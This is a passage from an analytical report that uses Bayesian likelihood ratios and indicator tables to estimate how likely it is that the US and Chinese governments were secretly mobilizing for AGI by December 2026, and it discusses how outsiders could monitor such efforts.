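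Contracts took longer to become public. Biddle (2026) used a similar lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies had signed the agreements in July 2025, fourteen months earlier. All four provide for a two-way exchange of information, a detail missing from the official announcements. A lawsuit about a secret AGI contract would probably take at least as long, and somebody would first have to suspect that the contract existed.

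Legislators can detect spending more easily than informal arrangements. They can demand documents and question officials, but they have to know what to ask about. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August 2026, but by then the White House had already announced that the framework existed. The leaders of a secret programme may also deliberately avoid Congress. The AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders did so partly because they feared losing their funding.

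In China, outsiders learn almost nothing about mobilization from courts and legislators. Nearly all the evidence comes from company filings, tenders and journalists with unnamed sources.

Foreign intelligence services may know first. Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that China has penetrated every American frontier lab. If they are right, Beijing could learn of a secret arrangement before most of Congress did, as Moscow did with the atomic bomb. Intelligence services rarely publish what they find, so outsiders might see only a reaction, such as a rival state suddenly speeding up its own programme. Sometimes there is no visible reaction. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed so little interest that Truman seems to have thought he hadn't understood. If a foreign government does leak what it knows, outsiders should ask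 for documents, because that government may want to embarrass its rival or justify its own programme.

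## Reading the indicators for the United States and China in December 2026

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had each done several things that a government mobilizing for AGI might do, but most of these actions had more ordinary explanations that fit about as well. Given this evidence, the author estimates a probability of roughly 3% to 14% that the United States is mobilizing and 4% to 20% that China is. All the likelihood ratios behind these estimates are also the author's judgments, and readers who disagree can change the inputs and recalculate the probabilities.

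### How likely was it to begin with?

The best starting point for the United States is a forecasting workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that Americans built it by the end of 2035. To count as leading the project, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and acquire the finished model.

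The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Three hours of discussion changed hardly anyone's mind. At about the same time, the forecast on Metaculus was only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

Participants also saw a historical base rate. The organizers had collected 35 American innovations and identified which came from government-led projects. The government-led share was 78% for megaprojects, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering technologies, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies, and 23% for past advances in AI. A simple statistical model that weighted the five categories equally predicted 59% for the new system, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Anderson-Samways had also compiled 27.5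 important technologies from 1880 to 2023, counting shared projects as fractions. The US government controlled about 7.7 of them, or 28%. Its share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in other years.

These base rates may not transfer to AI. The samples are small. Only eight of the 27.5 technologies cost the equivalent of billions of dollars today, and the government controlled three of them, so reclassifying a single case would move that rate from 38% to 25% or 50%. The lists also consist mostly of technologies that worked, which leaves out state projects that failed. The biggest difference is that companies can now fund projects on the scale of the megaprojects. Governments led most of those partly because no company could afford them, but four technology companies plan to spend up to $740 billion this year.

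*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion article, took the workshop as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible", but the workshop's 34% forecast is too high to confirm that. The participants did doubt that a government laboratory would build the system (4%), or that officials would nationalize a company midway (4%) or compel one to do the work (3%). They gave higher odds to a government-led consortium (14%) and a contract with one private lab (9%). Either arrangement would leave the researchers at private companies, where outsiders would find the state's role hardest to see.

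The workshop asked who would build a future system, so its answer has to be converted into the chance that an effort already exists. If the 34% were spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2035, about 5 percentage points would fall before the end of 2026. If the period ended in 2030 instead, about 9 points would fall before then. The true figure could be higher, because a government might mobilize and still lose to a private lab. It could also be lower, because the workshop did not require the $10 billion commitment, one of the four conditions for a state AGI effort.

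Most reasonable priors fall between 3% and 15%. One reason to lean towards 15% is Anthropic's Mythos model, which The Cairo Review describes as an early case of a model crossing a recognized danger threshold.

There is no comparable starting point for China. Beijing can direct companies more easily than Washington can, but it has far fewer advanced chips to give them. It is hard to say which matters more, so this section uses the same two priors for both countries, and any difference in the results comes from the evidence.

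### Signs that share a cause

Suppose an observer sees five signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 2⁵ = 32, which would raise a 10% estimated probability of mobilization to about 78%. But if fear of AI cyberattacks produced all five, the signs overlap as evidence, like the late lights and full car parks on the KGB's checklist. A joint ratio of 3 might then be fairer, which would give 25%.

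Missing signs are linked in the same way. Nobody has reported a $10 billion budget line for frontier training, a DX rating for it, clearances for core training staff, a government customer taking over a frontier-scale site, or several labs going quiet at once about part of their training. The probabilities already given for these signs imply a likelihood ratio between 0.61 and 0.86 for each absence. Multiplying the five ratios gives 0.20, which would cut a 10% estimate to about 2%.

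But a government that quietly directed one existing lab could show none of the five signs. Suppose half of mobilizing governments would do that, and the other half would show at least one sign 90% of the time. The chance of seeing no signs from a mobilizing government is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. If a government that wasn't mobilizing would show none 90% of the time, the joint ratio is 0.55 / 0.9, or about 0.6. Adding more signs of the same kind would hardly lower the ratio, because the quiet half would avoid those too.

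### The United States

The table scores each indicator as if it were the only one. "Not seen" means no public account is known, which is weaker evidence than a thorough search that found nothing. An indicator that outsiders couldn't observe either way has a ratio of 1.

| Indicator | Status | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of models before release; the June export controls | Seen | 1.0–1.5 | Officials restrained finished models |
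| Pause in AI cryptography research | Seen | 1.0–1.5 | A code-breaking agency had its own motives |
| Classified cyber tests; halt to published evaluations | Seen | 1.0–1.4 | Secrecy about tests also hinders hackers |
| Former intelligence officers at labs | Seen | 1.0–1.1 | Labs expect spies |
| Genesis, the "Super Intelligence" order and Force, the Accord | Seen | 0.9–1.2 | Little money and no power over training |
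| Threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic | Seen | 0.9–1.2 | The quarrel was over terms of use, and officials then cut ties |
| Talk of public stakes in labs | Seen | 1.0–1.2 | A small shareholder doesn't choose training runs |
| Classified cloud capacity, Solstice, AI sites on federal land | Seen | 1.0–1.3 | Useful to a project, but many others will use them |
| $10 billion line for frontier training | Not seen | 0.6–0.8 | An open programme would probably need one |
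| DX rating for frontier training | Not seen | 0.85–0.95 | Few mobilizing governments would show it |
| Clearances for core training staff | Not seen | 0.75–0.95 | Job notices might have revealed them |
| Several labs silent at once about part of training | Not seen | 0.7–0.95 | A fall in papers takes months to show |
| Government takeover of a frontier-scale site's capacity | Not seen | 0.7–0.95 | Other customers might have complained |
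| Private agreement about a lab's next training run | Unobservable | 1 | Few people would know |
| Classified spending on AI | Unobservable | 1 | Only broad totals are public |

Talk of public stakes in AI companies can look like a step towards nationalization. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump was considering direct government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July, Sam Altman floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. When Time magazine asked Trump that autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and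 Anthropic*).

A 5% holding would give the public a share of the profits without letting officials decide what to train. A lab's chief executive and Senator Bernie Sanders also supported the idea, but they want different things from it. A stake would be better evidence of mobilization if it came with board seats, a veto over research plans or a requirement that the lab reserve computing power for the state.

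Fear of AI-enabled hacking and theft is an obvious common cause of the first four signs in the table. The table below scores that explanation alongside mobilization, starting from a 10% probability of mobilization, which lies between the two priors. "Mobilization" includes governments that also fear hacking, so the three rows don't overlap.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of all four signs | After |
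|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilization for AGI | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Fear of hacking and theft, without mobilization | 70% | 28% | 85% |
| Neither | 20% | 2% | 2% |

The signs raise the probability of mobilization, but only because they nearly rule out a government that has neither concern. They barely distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The joint ratio for mobilization is 1.35, whereas multiplying the top values of the four separate rows would have given about 3.5.

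Grouping the other signs in a similar way gives the following result:

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs linked to hacking and theft | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| New offices, the Anthropic threat, talk of stakes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Government compute | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Missing signs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All together | 0.32 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Result from a 3% prior | 1% | 3% | 7% |
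| Result from a 15% prior | 5% | 14% | 30% |

With the middle values, the evidence barely changes the estimate, so the range of 3% to 14% comes mostly from the choice of prior. The outer limits of 1% and 30% apply only if every group is off in the same direction, which is possible but unlikely.

After the prior, the likelihood ratio for missing signs affects the result most. With a prior of 10%, the middle values give a probability of 9%. Changing only the missing-signs ratio gives 6% at a ratio of 0.4 and 12% at 0.8. The lower ratio suits a reader who thinks Washington couldn't direct a lab for a year without a leak.

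### China

China's stated aims need more attention than America's, because Chinese plans mention general AI much more often. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that AGI is now part of state planning. Beijing and several provinces have started local AGI initiatives since 2020, and in August 2025 the central government's "AI+" action plan tied AGI-linked targets to national modernization goals. On this account, frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy are two parts of one strategy.

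Others see much less of a race. Panelists whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized thought China currently gives more weight to using AI across existing industries, and warned against describing a symmetric race to AGI. Loke argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence.

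The Chinese wording also makes these plans hard to interpret. The usual term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term covers a search for more broadly capable AI, which may or may not reach human level. In a plan, the term could mean AGI in the strict sense or simply a model that handles many tasks. Jamestown may well be right that officials want both frontier breakthroughs and economic benefits, but that doesn't show that they have committed $10 billion to AGI under one command.

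| Indicator | Status | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for selected AI staff and relatives | Seen | 1.2–1.8 | Officials pick individuals, but mostly fear losing them |
| Pressure on labs to use Chinese chips; priority for Huawei | Seen | 0.9–1.2 | Helps chipmakers and can slow labs |
| State AI funds; party science commission | Seen | 1.0–1.3 | They cover whole industries and all of science |
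| Secret chipmaking project | Seen | 1.0–1.2 | Its aim is independence in chips |
| Plans and local programmes that name general AI | Seen | 1.1–1.6 | The term is elastic |
| Emphasis on spreading AI through the economy | Seen | 0.7–0.95 | A crash programme would concentrate resources |
| Labs dropping products or withholding weights together | Not seen | 0.8–0.95 | Competition among labs still looks normal |
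| About 70 billion yuan for one lab or group of labs | Not seen | 0.85–0.95 | The sum could be scattered among many documents |
| Rival firms' researchers at one state laboratory | Not seen | 0.85–0.95 | Officials could hide it for months |
| Published order to AI companies | Not seen | 0.95–1.0 | Beijing wouldn't need one |
| Party instructions to lab chiefs; military compute | Unobservable | 1 | Almost no public trace |

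The "not seen" rows are less certain for China than for the United States, because a Chinese-language report from the last few months could have gone unnoticed abroad. China's ratios for those rows are therefore closer to 1.

Some evidence suggests that the labs were behaving like competitors early in 2026. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that Chinese labs released five major models within a month while Washington fought with Anthropic. The Cairo Review also found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex.

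The strongest rival explanation for the first three signs is industrial policy combined with a fear of losing people and technology. Suppose this explanation has a prior probability of 70%, and the chance of seeing all three signs is 40% if it is true, 50% if the government is mobilizing, and 5% if the government has neither motive. Seeing the signs then raises a 10% estimate of mobilization to about 15% and the rival explanation to 82%. The joint ratio is about 1.5. The chipmaking project has much the same motive, so adding it leaves this group's ratio unchanged.

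| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over people, chips and money | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Stated aims | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Missing signs | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| All together | 0.56 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Result from a 3% prior | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Result from a 15% prior | 9% | 20% | 33% |

The middle values give 4% to 20%. This is a little higher than for the United States, mostly because missing signs are weaker evidence against mobilization in China. The gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so it doesn't show that China is ahead in mobilizing. The prior again matters most. With a prior of 10%, the middle values give 13%. That estimate becomes 10% if the stated-aims ratio is 0.8 and 18% if it is 1.5, so the dispute between Jamestown and its critics has a real effect on the answer.

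### More control, but for what?

The Cairo Review says that "soft nationalization is already underway" in the United States. That is hard to dispute as a description of control over the labs. Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, and several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to their models, regardless of the voluntary rules. The probability that Washington has more control over frontier labs than it had two years earlier is above 95%.

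The United States has teams with the ability and compute to carry out a state AGI effort, but they belong to companies that choose their own training runs. There is no public sign that the government has made AGI its target, taken the power to decide what those teams train next, or put $10 billion under one command. China comes closer to making AGI a state target because of its plans, and closer to directing training because officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips. No public evidence shows that it has fully done either.

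These may instead be ordinary security and purchasing measures, though officials used the laws behind the Anthropic designation in an unusual way. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* sets out the administration's argument that the government can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse, an argument any large customer might make. But as CFR points out, Congress wrote those laws with foreign threats such as Huawei and Kaspersky in mind, and they did not authorize Defense Secretary Hegseth's demand that other companies stop doing business with Anthropic.

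The US government's inconsistent treatment of Anthropic's models suggests that it was not following a single plan. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, some officials were phasing the models out while others were trying to give agencies more access to them. An administration that had secretly decided to build AGI could still be this disorganized, but it would have had a strong reason to resolve the conflict quickly.

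Growing government control over the labs makes a later mobilization easier. Once officials have a classified channel to each lab, contacts there with security clearances, and a habit of making informal requests, they could start directing research while taking fewer new steps that outsiders could notice. A low estimate for December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate for 2028 should also be low.

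### Who already keeps watch

The most developed open-source attempt to track a national effort is the prototype "watchboard" that Hannas and colleagues built at CSET. They listed indicators and search terms to run against research papers, news and the web. Their general indicators include secret AI programmes, the disappearance of significant researchers or lines of research, physical expansion, rising budgets and the movement of known specialists to one place.

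The pilot had one success and one instructive failure. Xiamen University had ended an AGI project in 2011, and an international survey of AGI programmes later dropped it. In 2021, the team searched for papers, partnerships and staff, and found ample evidence that the university was moving back towards such research.

It missed a larger development in Wuhan. A school at Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in one academic database in 2020. A scientist at another university in the city had received a $10.2 million grant for brain mapping, nearly ninety times the average in the team's sample, but the team excluded it from its totals as an outlier. In May 2021 Wuhan opened an AI computing centre, and a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI" platform there. The team noticed the development only afterwards. In warning work an outlier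 may be the first sign of concentrated effort, so analysts should investigate it before removing it from the data.

Hannas and colleagues thought that a permanent version could start with 11 people, most of them fluent in Chinese. CSET researchers repeated the call for open-source monitoring in July 2023, when an assessment of Chinese scientific papers supported China's public claim to be working towards AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chinese doubts about such models as a path to general AI. Those doubts matter because observers who watch only chatbot makers could miss a state project that uses a different approach.

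The watchboard tracks what scientists are researching, not who commands and pays them. A country could produce hundreds of AGI papers without a state AGI effort, or have a state effort that publishes nothing. Epoch AI's database of data centres and the public forecasting questions cover other parts of the problem, but none of these projects combines research, money, legal powers and compute in one regular estimate. There is demand for such an estimate. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage, which would be harder than detecting a state AGI programme.

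### Do other governments have one?

South Korea is a candidate. Its science ministry said in January 2025 that it would seek approval for an AGI research programme of about 1 trillion won, or roughly $700 million. The plan has an explicit goal and a proposed budget, but it is awaiting a feasibility review and isn't yet funded. Even full funding would be only about 7% of the $10 billion minimum. That could support useful science, but not a frontier training effort to compete with American companies.

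According to Jamestown, several Chinese local governments also back work that they label general AI. Checking the rest of the world properly would mean reading the research budgets of dozens of countries in their own languages, so the lack of another famous example is weak evidence that none exists. A government without its own frontier lab would need foreign chips and models, so its suppliers might notice an effort before its voters did.

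### What would change these estimates most

The next table shows how far one new observation would move the estimate for each country. It starts from the middle estimates with a 10% prior, which are 9% for the United States and 13% for China.

| Country | Observation | Chance if mobilizing | Chance if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A contract or order that lets officials choose a lab's next training run | 20% | 0.5% | 80% |
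| United States | $10 billion for frontier training under one official | 40% | 2% | 66% |
| United States | Clearances for core training staff | 25% | 2% | 55% |
| United States | A Defense Production Act finding that lets frontier labs cooperate | 15% | 2% | 43% |
| United States | Full text of the review framework, with no role for officials in training | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| China | Researchers from rival firms at one state laboratory | 25% | 2% | 66% |
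| China | Chips taken from several companies and given to one lab | 30% | 4% | 54% |
| China | Several leading labs stop releasing weights in the same quarter | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| China | An end to travel approvals for private AI staff | 10% | 20% | 7% |

Some of the upward figures are slightly too low, because a sign that appeared would no longer count among the missing ones. The observations are also not independent, so anyone who saw two at once would have to look for a common cause before multiplying their figures.

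Two American deadlines could provide early evidence. The stopgap spending law that funds the Energy Department expires on 11 December, and its replacement could contain an exception for a new AI programme. The Pentagon's steering committee on technologies that could lead to AGI must report by 31 January 2027. If it publicly recommended a government-directed programme, a likelihood ratio of about 3 would be reasonable, which would raise the American estimate from 9% to 23%. A recommendation to keep buying models from companies would lower the estimate only slightly, because the committee could put any more ambitious recommendation in a classified annex.

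China has no similar schedule. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing is likely to consider harder measures if an indispensable lab resists guidance, a crisis over Taiwan threatens China's access to chips, or an American lab crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms. Any of these would be a reason to think mobilization more likely, even before new signs of it appeared. The most useful routine check is still who gets the scarce chips.
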